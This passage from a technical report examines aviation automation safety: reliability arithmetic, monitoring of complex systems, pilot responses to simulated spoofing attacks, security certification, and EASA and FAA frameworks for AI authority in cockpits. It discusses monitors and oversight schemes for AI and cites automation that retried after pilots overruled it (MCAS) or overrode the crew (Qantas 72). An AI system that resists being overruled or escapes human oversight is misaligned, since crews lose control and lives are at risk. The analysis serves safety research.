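2. They draw who controls what and who receives which feedback. The pilot and the automated copilot can both command the gear, and sensors report its position to both. A second diagram covers management.
3. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe. Someone might fail to lower the gear, lower it too late, lower it at too high a speed, or raise it when the aircraft is about to touch down.
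4. They look for causes. The pilot may believe that the automation has lowered the gear, while the automation is waiting for the pilot's order.

In the last example, the lever, the sensors and the software all work, so a fault tree built from component failures could easily miss the problem. The diagram of who controls what leads the analyst directly to ask how each party knows what the other has done. STPA can show designers what to prevent, but it does not give a probability, so it cannot show whether the remaining risk meets the 10⁻⁹ limit.

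### Surviving n flight hours

Testing cannot supply that figure either. Rushby assumes that one airliner type flies about 10⁹ hours over its operational life and is tested for 10⁵ hours. If every failure rate seems equally likely before testing, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of going n more hours without one is about t ÷ (t + n). After 10⁵ failure-free hours of testing, that chance is one half for another 10⁵ hours and one in 10,000 for 10⁹ hours.

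Engineers get further by examining the requirements, design and code until they have reason to believe that the software has no faults. Let p be the probability that it has none, and f the chance per hour that it fails if it does have a fault. The probability of surviving n hours is

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The table compares a system without any such assurance to one for which p is 0.9. In both, f is one in a million.

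| Flight hours | Survival, p = 0 | Survival, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| 10⁶ | 0.368 | 0.937 |
| 10⁷ | 0.00005 | 0.900 |
| 10⁹ | practically 0 | 0.900 |

A system with this fault has a 90% chance of passing the 10⁵-hour test, even though its failure rate is a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Passing raises confidence that the software is fault-free only from 90% to 90.9%. Over the life of the fleet, the chance of survival comes almost entirely from p, which the engineers had to establish before the first flight.

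Even 0.9 is too low, because one aircraft type in ten would have a fault. Rushby therefore adds experience in service, using a theory from City University in London. With p above 0.9, and under the worst assumptions about f, the second term stays well above zero if the system has already flown at least a tenth of the n hours without failure. The manufacturer can therefore build up experience in stages instead of flying 10⁸ hours in advance. A hundred thousand test hours would support the first million in service, that million would support the next step to ten million, and two more tenfold steps would reach 10⁹ hours.

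The first passenger flights then provide part of the evidence. This is acceptable only if the authorities ground the fleet as soon as a failure appears, but the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the Lion Air accident. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. A major software update, or learning in service, would weaken the case for counting earlier flight hours.

Engineers have little basis for choosing p for a machine learning system, because they have training data instead of the requirements and design they would normally inspect.

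### Pervasive monitoring

Rushby proposes leaving the complicated system largely as it is and adding a simpler monitor that checks the system's behaviour against explicit safety rules, such as when the wheels should be down. If the system breaks a rule, the monitor triggers a safe alternative. He calls this pervasive monitoring and suggests that industry and regulators write the rules together, starting from official flying manuals.

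The chance of a failure that the monitor misses is at most the chance that the main system fails multiplied by the chance that the monitor has a fault. After 10⁵ test hours without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the main system's failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If engineers are 99% sure that the monitor has no faults, the product is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, still 300 times above the limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures. To meet that limit, they would need to be about 99.997% sure. This is a worst case, because a monitor with a fault would still catch many errors.

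The monitor must also detect what the aircraft is doing. In Dubai in 2016, the crew of an Emirates 777 tried to go around after touching down. The switches that normally command go-around thrust do not work after touchdown, so the engines stayed at idle. The aircraft climbed briefly, the crew raised the landing gear, and the aircraft sank back onto the runway. A monitor applying a rule about the landing gear would have had to distinguish a real climb from a failing one within seconds. Rushby presents monitoring as an idea that needs testing. He accepts that false alarms could be dangerous and that expert systems, an earlier attempt to turn human rules into programs, had disappointing results.

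### Verifying the pilot and the copilot as a team

A later NASA-funded project at Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, tried to prove properties of the human and the machine together. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis describes how the project modelled both as parts of one system. Each part has a contract, which is a set of guarantees that apply as long as certain assumptions hold. Software checks whether the contracts together ensure that the team stays safe, and repeats the analysis with faults, including a pilot who responds late.

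The project built a prototype copilot for two situations, an unreliable sensor and an aborted landing, and ran it in a simulation of a tiltrotor aircraft. The project also translated the copilot's program into a form that a model checker can analyse. A model checker searches all the states a model can reach for one that breaks a requirement, so it can find sequences that no test pilot tried. The project then let the copilot learn how early a particular pilot wanted a warning about an unreliable sensor, and proved again that the resulting system met each requirement.

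This improves on testing, but the problem was narrow. The prototype used Soar, a system based largely on explicit rules, and learned only a preference for one warning threshold. A large neural network would be much harder to translate and check.

The proof also depends on the pilot's contract. If the contract requires the pilot to respond to a warning within five seconds, the proof covers only pilots who do. Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX similarly assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. A formal model at least makes the assumed response time visible to regulators, and engineers can find the slowest response the design tolerates by lengthening that time until the proof fails. They would still need trials with pilots who are tired, surprised or flying alone to find out how many respond more slowly.

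## False data and attacks: the crew as the last check

A pilot can respond to a warning exactly as trained and still do the wrong thing if the warning is false. Faulty sensors supplied false data on Qantas Flight 72 and in the 737 MAX accidents. People outside the aircraft can also send false data, because many of the radio signals that airliners use carry no proof of who sent them. A random fault rarely comes at the worst moment, but an attacker can choose when to act and may affect several systems at once. Attacks can also damage the crew's trust in warnings, and a crew that has seen several false ones may ignore a real one.

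### Thirty pilots under attack

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, tested how airline pilots respond to such attacks. They recruited 30 pilots who were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been in recent years. Each pilot flew alone in a desktop simulator for about half an hour per flight. After a practice flight, each completed three more with a different attack on each, in the same order for everyone. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, but not which systems would go wrong or when. An experimenter pressed buttons on request and played the air traffic controller, but did not help with decisions.

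| | False traffic | False terrain warning | False glide path |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the pilot met | Repeated alerts about aircraft that did not exist | "Terrain, Terrain, Pull Up" at about 500 feet on approach | Normal-looking guidance, about 350 feet too high |
| First response | 29 followed the instructions | 20 went around, 10 landed | 26 went around, 4 landed |
| Pilots who felt less safe | 28 | 14 | 19 |

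While the collision avoidance system was in full mode, all but one of the pilots obeyed its instructions to climb or descend, as the rules require. On average, they received between four and five instructions before switching to a mode that shows traffic but gives no instructions. By the end, 15 pilots were using that mode, 11 had put the system on standby, and four still had it in full mode. Six made extra manoeuvres to avoid the phantom aircraft, and two returned to the departure airport.

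Most of the pilots who turned the system down had worked out that the traffic was false. It moved oddly, the controller could not see it, and some pilots said they normally get at most one instruction a year to climb or descend. But they had no checklist for responding to false traffic. Three of the four pilots who kept full alerts also thought the traffic was false, but they went on climbing and descending because they thought turning the system down was riskier. One pilot compared the effect to "crying wolf".

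The terrain warning came in good weather near the runway, where a crew that is certain of its position may disregard it. Seven of the ten who landed had recognised it as false. Of the 20 who went around, 11 switched the system off before landing, eight landed with the alarm sounding, and one went around again before switching it off. That makes 12 who silenced a working safety system, and none of them would have trusted it later in the flight. (In their discussion of trust, Smith and colleagues put the number at 18, but 18 is the number who landed without switching it off.)

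The false glide path set off no alarm and led to a touchdown point too far along the runway. Many pilots said everything had seemed fine until they saw the lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is too high. They began their go-arounds at 930 feet on average. For the next approach, nine chose satellite guidance, eight used only the left-right beam of the landing system, six flew by eye, and three used other aids.

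Smith and colleagues report that all 30 pilots noticed the error, including the four who landed after correcting it by eye. This result easily supports the assumption that crews miss one such error in four on a Category I approach. But the pilots succeeded largely because they could see the runway lights, which in fog would appear very late or not at all. The ground monitors used for a Category III approach would not help either, because they check for faults in the airport's own signal.

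The pilots were probably more suspicious than an airline crew would be, since they had signed up for a study of attacks and had already faced one or two by the later flights. They also had no colleague to share the work, and 26 of them felt at least somewhat limited by the simulator. The exact proportions are therefore a poor guide to airline service. The variety of the responses is more informative, because these pilots had similar training and faced identical events.

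Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought simulator training for attacks would be valuable, though they were speaking to the person who had run the experiment, which may have influenced their answers. Some warned that such training could teach pilots to distrust systems that are nearly always right. Smith and colleagues suggest teaching crews how an attack differs from an ordinary fault and telling them honestly how likely an attack is.

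### False terrain warnings in service

Crews already meet false terrain warnings on ordinary flights. Satellite navigation is subject to jamming, which blocks the signals, and spoofing, which replaces them with counterfeits. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin issued in July, describes an increase in these events since February 2022, with further growth in their intensity, sophistication and severity. The worst-affected areas are near conflicts and include the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Middle East and the Baltic. The bulletin gives no figures for this trend and no rate of false warnings.

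Smith's pilots faced a false alarm from the older part of the terrain warning system, which measures height above the ground by radio. The newer, predictive part compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so a wrong satellite position can make the system place the aircraft next to a mountain that is far away. EASA reports false "pull up" alerts in cruise, descent, approach and landing. It had already reported in its July 2024 revision that some crews responded with steep climbs they had not coordinated with controllers. The terrain warning also takes priority over traffic alerts while the climb may be bringing the aircraft close to others.

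Crews have no cockpit alert that distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Jamming is usually obvious because systems stop receiving signals, but spoofing can go unnoticed for longer. The effects of spoofing may also continue after the aircraft has left the area, for example on the approach to an airport hundreds of miles away.

EASA advises crews to check their position with ground beacons, compare satellite time with other clocks, and watch the navigation system's own estimate of its error. Near a spoofing area, it advises them to listen closely to the controllers' frequencies and use standard phrases to report anything odd. It also advises airlines to train crews for these events and to check before each flight that backup equipment works, and manufacturers to assess what happens when interference affects several systems at once. These recommendations are voluntary because EASA does not currently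 consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify a mandatory directive.

EASA also wants countries to keep instrument landing systems and radio beacons running as a backup for satellite navigation. Nine of Smith's pilots used satellite navigation as the backup when the instrument landing system gave them false guidance. Ground-based and satellite navigation are sensible backups for each other as long as only one is under attack.

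The advice to crews has no rule for when they may disregard a "pull up" warning, and refers them to the manufacturer's guidance. A rough calculation shows why regulators would hesitate to write one. Suppose ignoring a genuine warning always ends in a crash, and an unnecessary climb does so once in 10,000 cases. A crew with no other evidence should then climb, as trained, even if almost every warning is false, as long as at least about one in 10,000 is genuine.

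Crews often have other evidence, such as an ordinary altimeter, which works by air pressure. No mountain reaches 30,000 feet, so if the altimeter correctly shows a height well above that, a terrain warning must be false. Pilots have to remember this within a second or two, which is hard because they are trained to pull up first.

### If the computer flew the pull-up

Automatic ground-collision avoidance removes the risk that a pilot ignores or misses a true warning. Ten of Smith's pilots landed despite a false one, however, and a computer that trusted the same data would have flown the escape manoeuvre every time. Consider a hypothetical airliner on which the computer does this and the crew does not intervene. Let

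- g be the number of genuine warnings per million flights, and s the number of false ones
- h be the chance that a crew fails to act on a genuine warning
- q be the share of false warnings that a crew obeys
- c be the chance that an unnecessary climb ends in a fatal accident.

If the crew flies the manoeuvre, the expected number of fatal accidents per million flights is

gh + sqc

If the computer flies it and never misses a genuine warning, the number is

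sc

The simulator study suggests a q of two thirds. The other values here are invented: g is 1, h is 0.1 and c is one in 10,000.

| False warnings per million flights | Accidents, crew flies | Accidents, computer flies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

With few false warnings, the computer prevents nearly every accident. At 3,000 false warnings the two designs perform equally well, and at 10,000 the computer causes as many accidents as it prevents. Three of the ten pilots who landed said they would have gone around in a real aircraft. Counting them as go-arounds would raise q to 23 in 30, and the two designs would then be equal at about 4,300 false warnings.

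Distrust raises this threshold further. If 40% of crews switch off the warning, as 12 of the 30 eventually did, those crews miss every genuine warning and obey no false ones. Then h rises to 0.46, q falls to 0.4, and the crew's version is safer only above about 7,700 false warnings per million flights. This assumes that nobody switches off the automatic version, though crews would surely want to after a few unnecessary climbs.

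The calculation probably makes the computer look better than it is, because interference affects every aircraft in an area. If ten aircraft in the same airspace receive the same false position, perhaps six or seven crews would climb, at slightly different moments, while ten computers running the same software would all climb. The controller would then have more conflicts to resolve, so c is higher than it is for a single aircraft.

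Checking the data would help more than giving more authority to either the crew or the computer. Suppose the computer compares the satellite position with an independent source before it acts, which blocks 90% of false warnings but also 5% of genuine ones. At 10,000 false warnings, this reduces the automatic version's accident rate from 1.00 to 0.15 per million flights. If the same check filters warnings before they reach a crew, the crew's rate falls from 0.77 to 0.21. Where interference is rare, the check makes the automatic version worse, raising its rate from 0.001 to 0.05. The check also fails against an attacker who can deceive both sources, though that takes more skill and money than deceiving one.

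### What security certification examines

Engineers assessing safety under section 25.1309 may multiply the failure rates of two satellite receivers only if the receivers fail independently. A counterfeit signal can cause both to give false positions at once, so the multiplied rate does not measure the risk of an attack.

Aviation regulators therefore require a separate security assessment. The main standard has two equivalent versions, DO-326A from the American body RTCA and ED-202A from its European counterpart EUROCAE. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) accepts it as a means of compliance. The manufacturer lists what needs protection, traces the routes an attack could take, and works out the consequences for safety. It then weighs their severity against the difficulty of the attack, adds protection where the risk is too high, and repeats the process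 until the remaining risk is acceptable. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2024), known as ED-202B, has replaced ED-202A, mainly to improve guidance on assessing design changes.

The security assessment uses the difficulty of an attack instead of its probability because nobody can measure how often an attacker will try. The severity grades still come from the safety assessment, so they may include credit for the pilots' response. For example, engineers might grade a false position as major because they expect the crew to notice that it disagrees with another instrument. That grade is too low if an attack also affects the other instrument or gives the crew no sign of a fault. A careful security team would look for this, but none of the steps in AMC 20-42 requires a trial of how pilots respond. The document describes tests of the security protection, including tests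 from an attacker's point of view where necessary.

The American rule is still a proposal. The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) calls the agency's existing rules, including 25.1309, inadequate for the security of connected aircraft. Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has addressed the problem through special conditions for each design. The new rule would require every applicant for certification of a large aeroplane to identify, assess and mitigate the risks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", much as European rules have done since 2020. The FAA includes satellite navigation data among the possible sources of vulnerability, but its definition of these interactions excludes electromagnetic jamming. It is less clear whether the definition covers counterfeit signals, which arrive by radio as jamming does but put false data into the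 receiver.

In July 2026, *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, still described the rule as proposed. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, updated in mid-September, lists no final version. Meanwhile, special conditions continue, and Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported new ones in June.

GAO found that both the current practice and the proposed rule match the main federal and industry practices for reducing cyber risk. Those practices cover choosing, implementing, testing and monitoring security measures, but not how a deceived crew behaves. GAO also says that nobody has reported a successful cyberattack on avionics. This is consistent with EASA's account of widespread spoofing only if a cyberattack means breaking into the equipment, because a receiver that accepts a counterfeit signal may be working as designed.

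The FAA expects its rule to change little for manufacturers, because it would mostly write existing practice into law. Evidence about the crew would still have to come from elsewhere. Section 25.1302 requires evaluations of how pilots use their equipment, and before settling the severity grades, a manufacturer could add tests of how two-pilot crews respond to false data they do not expect. Analysis alone is a weak substitute for such tests. For example, Smith and colleagues expected from their analysis on paper that the false terrain warning would cause more trouble than it did in the simulator.

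## European and American rules for AI that works with pilots

EASA and the FAA are both preparing for cockpit systems that use machine learning, which existing certification methods do not fit well. EASA grades an AI system by how much authority it has, and has drafted rules for the lower and middle grades. The FAA classifies each automated task by what the automation can do and what the pilot must still do, and has offered this scheme for discussion with industry.

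### EASA's levels

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four broad levels, from 0 to 3. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the agency's latest concept paper, gives the finer divisions. (Concept papers contain guidance that EASA expects to develop into rules later.) The examples in the table are illustrative, and those for 1A to 2B loosely follow cockpit use cases in EASA's 2024 concept paper.

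| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses data in the background | Has no direct contact with it | Cleaning up sensor data for another system |
| 1A | Improves what the pilot perceives | Decides and acts | A camera display that marks the runway |
| 1B | Helps the pilot choose | Decides and acts | Suggesting the next radio frequency |
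| 2A | Acts towards the pilot's goal | Directs it and can override it | Taxiing along a route the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Works with the pilot towards a shared goal | Supervises it and can override it | An automated crew member that takes over the radio when the pilot is busy |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in when alerted | A cargo aircraft with a supervisor on the ground |
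| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing | An aircraft that nobody can take over |

Level 1 is advisory. Levels 2A, 2B and 3A are intermediate levels of authority, because a person can still take back control.

Descriptions of the human's role in 3A differ. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans can override a 3A system. According to mefby, a human steps in when the system raises an alert. A supervisor who looks only when alerted can correct only the problems that the system recognises, even with full power to override it.

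In cooperation (2A), the AI helps the pilot reach the pilot's own goal. In collaboration (2B), the two share a goal, keep each other informed and can change how they divide the work as they go. If a taxiway closes, a 2A system might stop and wait for a new route. A 2B system might propose one and ask the tower for clearance while the pilot watches for other aircraft.

This distinction is useful for deciding how much the pilot and machine need to communicate, but less useful for settling disagreements between them, because the pilot can override both kinds of system. It is also independent of the difference between management by consent and management by exception. A 2A taxi system could wait for approval before each turn (consent) or turn unless the pilot brakes (exception), and either version would help the pilot reach the same goal.

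According to mefby, EASA describes Level 2 as a gradual release of partial authority but still considers the human predominantly responsible at 2B. Pilots therefore hand over some authority to the machine before they are relieved of responsibility.

### What the draft rules require at Level 2

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It presents them as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general AI law. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first of two stages. This notice contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, and a second is to connect them to the rules for aircraft, operations and air traffic control.

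120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an account of the main articles on a website for drone operators, says that the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2. They exclude four kinds of system:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that keep learning in service
- systems that combine machine learning with explicit reasoning and have a high safety impact
- AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check.

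Applicants classify hazards from H1, which involves deaths, to H5, which has no effect, and estimate how likely each is. The result determines an assurance level between 2 and 6. The summary gives the example of automated taxiing, which might be H3 with assurance level 3.

EASA told Halldale that, for AI assurance, applicants will have to define the conditions in which the system is supposed to work (its operational domain) and show that their data represent those conditions. They must keep training and test data independent, trace where the data came from and monitor performance in service. The system may learn only offline, and the manufacturer must introduce each update through a documented change process.

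These requirements partly replace the code inspection that engineers rely on for ordinary software. Good performance on independent data from a system's declared domain justifies some confidence in the system, but not the near-certainty that its software is fault-free, which Rushby's argument requires.

On human factors, 120magl reports that a Level 2 system must explain itself to its user during operation, support shared situation awareness between human and AI, let them reallocate tasks, and help manage errors. The website's example is an air traffic control assistant that explains its proposed solution to a conflict and lets the controller override it instantly. EASA, as quoted by Halldale, says it set these requirements because operators must understand the system's limitations and be able to intervene safely.

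EASA's slides *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* include an objective that a Level 2 system should carry no risk of creating attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating the user. This could be hard to apply to an automated crew member. Rushby wanted such a system to work out which mistaken belief a captain held and choose the evidence most likely to change it. A sceptical assessor might call that manipulation, even though it would be good practice for a human copilot.

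Several decisions about authority remain with the applicant. The requirements in 120magl's account do not specify how long a pilot must have to override an action, what the system should do if the pilot does not answer, or whether it may try again after being overruled. That last question matters because MCAS did try again, five seconds after each correction. (The draft would not have applied to MCAS in any case. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gives a definition that covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and MCAS followed explicit rules.)

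EASA acknowledges in its conference paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That is the right question, but an applicant could answer it with either a careful argument or a trial in which pilots are taken by surprise, and the trial would be much stronger evidence.

Pilots' unions object to giving AI even limited operational authority where safety is critical. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that regulators should avoid rules that could be read as granting it. In their joint position, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (December 2025), ECA and the international pilots' federation (IFALPA) call for humans to keep full control and accountability. Taken literally, this would rule out most of Level 2. An ordinary autopilot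 already has operational authority in the sense that it moves the controls, so the unions cannot be objecting to automatic action as such. Their objection is more persuasive against Level 2B, where the AI may choose an action that the pilot did not ask for and cannot easily predict.

### The 2026 concept paper and the state of the rules

The proposed rules were still some way from adoption in September 2026. Comments were originally due on 10 February, but AVweb reports that the consultation closed in March, so EASA had probably extended the deadline. The agency had not yet published its responses or the second notice, which Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said would follow in 2026.

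EASA has moved on to Level 3. In June it released a third concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

The summary by mefby describes two substitutes for a pilot who watches continuously. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system imitates a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. It seems doubtful that delegated oversight would, since no human would be watching the flight. An independent monitor may well make the aircraft safer, as Rushby hoped, but improving safety is different from providing human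 oversight.

The paper also proposes that EASA could lower the required assurance by one level if an applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall. This responds to the complaint that certification considers only the accidents a safety system might cause, not those it prevents. However, the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, so ground-collision avoidance for civil aircraft, which the openGCAS project expected to need the highest level of assurance, would probably not qualify.

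Applicants could also collect evidence by running the system on real flights, in "shadow operations". If the system only calculates what it would have done, these flights can show how often it is right in ordinary service, but not whether pilots would notice its errors, because nobody on board is relying on it.

Manufacturers can start a project before the rules are final. In May 2023, EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* said that the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. The results of these projects are much less clear. EASA's paper of September 2026 describes AI assistance for aircrew as already being explored, but does not name a certified cockpit product or its level. Such a product may still exist, because a manufacturer can obtain approval for a single design before there are general rules.

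Mitchell told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals at 3B in 2050. These dates are one training manager's account of the agency's plans, and they may be out of date because AI has developed quickly since 2023. He advised flight schools to concentrate on Level 1 for now.

### The FAA's task categories

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from the principle that designers automate tasks, and that labels such as "autonomous aircraft" are too broad to base requirements on. It covers all automation, with or without AI, and has four categories.

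| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

The middle column is the most useful addition because it requires the manufacturer to declare whether safety depends on the pilot's attention. If it does, the automation is supervised, and the pilot must be able to recognise unwanted behaviour and correct it or take over. Otherwise, the automation must be reliable enough to work without supervision.

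Alternative automation may reach conditions it cannot handle, and the pilot must then perform the task. Taking over is demanding because the pilot had no duty to monitor the task beforehand. A designer who chooses this category would need to provide a long warning or keep the aircraft stable while the pilot assesses the situation. The crew of Air France 447, who were supposed to be monitoring their autopilot, had neither a long warning nor a stable aircraft.

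The table's last column does not fully describe a pilot's power to overrule the automation. On Qantas Flight 72, the captain could perform the task in the table's sense because he could normally control pitch, but for 1.8 seconds his stick had no effect while the computers pushed the nose down. The framework's definition of supervised automation comes closer to describing the power he needed, because it mentions correcting or taking over.

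The FAA acknowledges that the traditional methods of assessing system failures in certification "do not consider the range of pilot behavior and performance". It makes the manufacturer responsible for designing a system that is safe given the performance and behaviour expected of pilots. It also says that the designer must decide the pilot's role and make sure that a qualified pilot can carry it out. But the framework is a set of principles with no response times or acceptable miss rates, so a manufacturer could follow every principle and still assume that pilots respond in four seconds.

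The two agencies also disagree about terminology. EASA calls Level 2B "human-AI teaming". The FAA tells designers to avoid "teaming" and "assistant" because automation "is a tool, not a person", and such words may mislead pilots about what it can do. This principle comes from the FAA's earlier *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. EASA's draft makes much the same distinction by excluding systems that learn in operation.

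EASA and the FAA differ on design as well as terminology. EASA wants a 2B system to redistribute tasks during a flight, whereas the FAA wants fewer modes and behaviour that is predictable and unambiguous to the pilot. Section 25.1302 already requires such predictability. A system that hands the radio back whenever it estimates that the pilot is less busy might reduce average workload but still leave the pilot unsure, at a bad moment, who should answer the controller. Adaptive task sharing would need large benefits to outweigh that risk.

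### An AI diversion adviser under both schemes

Under EASA's scheme, the level of software that helps pilots divert to another airport depends on what it does. A display that only highlights closed runways would be 1A, and a ranked list of airports would be 1B. If the software also loads the route into the flight computer once the pilot has chosen an airport, it is probably 2A. If it discusses the plan, revises it and arranges part of it with air traffic control, it moves towards 2B.

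An FAA assessment would first divide the work into tasks. One plausible classification is:

| Task | Division of work | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Collect weather, closures and fuel figures | Program collects, pilot monitors | Supervised |
| Choose the airport | Program recommends, pilot decides | Assistive |
| Enter the route | Program enters it after approval, pilot checks | Supervised |
| Fly the route | Autopilot flies, pilot monitors | Supervised |

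Now suppose the manufacturer changes the design so that the program loads its preferred route unless the pilot cancels within 30 seconds. In the FAA's scheme, the choice of airport moves from assistive to supervised, because the automation can now make it. In EASA's scheme, the new version is still Level 2, but it could be 2A or 2B depending on how one reads the boundary between them. The task table shows more clearly that authority has moved, but it doesn't show whether 30 seconds is enough.

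The pilot's assumed behaviour could also decide whether EASA's draft applies. An aircraft that diverts to a closed airport with little fuel left may have nowhere else to go, which could be catastrophic. The draft excludes systems that could cause such an outcome, so a manufacturer would argue that the pilot will notice the closure in time, making the failure less severe and bringing the adviser within the rules. If EASA accepts pilot credit here as it does under section 25.1309, an untested assumption about crews would determine both whether the draft covers the system and what assurance level it needs. In EASA's minimum-crew trials, a lone pilot and a returning captain each overlooked a closed airport without any AI involved.

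Automatic loading also changes the number of errors that get through. Let

- w be the chance that a recommendation is wrong
- m₁ be the chance that the pilot misses the error while typing in the route
- m₂ be the chance that the pilot misses it when only approving the route
- t be the chance that the pilot makes a typing error and does not correct it.

If the pilot types, the chance of flying a wrong route is roughly wm₁ + t. If the program loads the route, it is wm₂. Automatic loading is therefore safer when

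t > w(m₂ − m₁)

With invented values of 1% for w, 10% for m₁, 20% for m₂ and 0.2% for t, typing produces a wrong route in 0.3% of diversions and automatic loading in 0.2%. If pilots who only approve the route miss 40% of the errors, automatic loading produces a wrong route in 0.4% of diversions, which is worse than typing. A manufacturer can measure w and t fairly easily, but to measure m₂ it would need realistic trials with wrong recommendations. In Layton's experiment, sketching a route by hand led several pilots to notice a risk that others missed when the computer drew the route, so it would be unwise to assume that m₂ equals m₁.

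### Experiments with AI support for diversions

Researchers have begun to study when in the decision these assistants should help. A conventional assistant recommends an airport only when the pilot has to choose one. The pilot must then work backwards from the recommendation to the facts that might support or undermine it. With forward support, the assistant provides relevant facts while the pilot is still forming a plan.

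Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, compared these approaches in a study of 32 professional pilots who worked through diversions in a realistic setting. Continuous support throughout the decision process helped the pilots reason forward and think beyond the system's limits. They decided faster when this support was combined with recommendations, although their forward reasoning could still be interrupted. Their comments suggested that they mainly wanted help gathering information quickly.

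*Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), an earlier interview study by some of the same researchers, had similar findings. In it, professional pilots discussed two rough prototypes. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set, and the other unobtrusively pointed out useful facts. The pilots said they would not trust such a tool blindly, but they also rejected features meant to adjust their trust while they were making a decision.

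These findings bear on the explanations that EASA wants. An explanation attached to a finished recommendation comes when the pilots least wanted to examine the tool. A notice about crosswinds an hour earlier would have helped them judge any later recommendation. A good 1A display might improve safety more than a persuasive 2A adviser, though nobody seems to have compared the two in tests that deliberately include serious errors.

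Commercial developers have started to build decision aids too. FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026. According to AVweb, it helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and the company says the pilot remains the decision-maker. That description fits Level 1B. Conference attendees chose the winners by vote, which measures interest in the idea rather than how crews perform with it.

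Neither study measured how often pilots accept a dangerous recommendation. A trial of similar size could set only a loose limit on that rate, as with the experiments on older automation. A trial meant to support pilot credit would need more pilots, two-person crews, and wrong advice that comes after many flights of good advice.

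## Authority left undecided at design time, and why research on it is thin

EASA's draft rules leave each manufacturer to decide how long a pilot has to override an AI system and what the system does if the pilot doesn't respond. Some earlier designs left similar questions open, but others failed even though their designers had settled them. The table compares the main cases, and its column on pilot credit includes informal expectations of the crew as well as formal claims in a safety assessment.

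| Case | Who acts first | Who can overrule | Time available | Pilot credit | Evidence behind it | Authority settled in design? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management by consent in simulated descents | Automation, after approval | Pilot, before the action | Part of a descent | None claimed | Trial with 30 pilots, who often missed the conflict | Yes |
| Airbus hard limits (Qantas 72) | Computers | Crew, by switching off equipment | Stick had no effect for 1.8 seconds | None for the pitch-down | Analysis that missed one cause | Yes |
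| MCAS on the 737 MAX | Automation | Pilot, with trim or cutout switches | Four seconds assumed | Immediate, correct response | Old test guidance; simulator tests without the other alerts | Yes, on an untested assumption |
| Air France 447 | Autopilot, until it disconnected | Nobody; the pilots had control | 46 seconds to the long stall warning | Crew finds the fault and reacts to a stall warning within seconds | Earlier flights that ended safely without the emergency manoeuvre | Yes, but with no support for the handover |
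| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Automation | Pilot, with a switch on the stick | Seconds | None | 1,670 test recoveries | Yes |
| Garmin Autoland | Automation, after a button press or automatic trigger | Any pilot able to fly | Until landing | None; assumes that nobody can fly | Six years of flight tests | Only for an incapacitated pilot |
| One pilot awake, one asleep | Lone pilot with autopilot | Captain by law, but not while asleep | 15 to 30 seconds after rapid decompression | Lone pilot copes until the other recovers | Simulator trials with 14 crews | No |
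| False terrain warnings | Pilot, on the system's command | Pilot | A second or two | Crew recognises false data | 30 pilots, each alone at a desktop simulator | Partly |
| EASA's draft for Level 2 | AI | Pilot | Not specified | Left to the applicant | Left to the applicant | Left to the applicant |

A person can overrule the automation in nearly every row, so an override does not make a design safe by itself. The rows differ much more in whether that person has the time and information to use the override. Boeing's soft limits on the 777 and 787 settle authority as clearly as Airbus's hard limits do, but in the pilot's favour.

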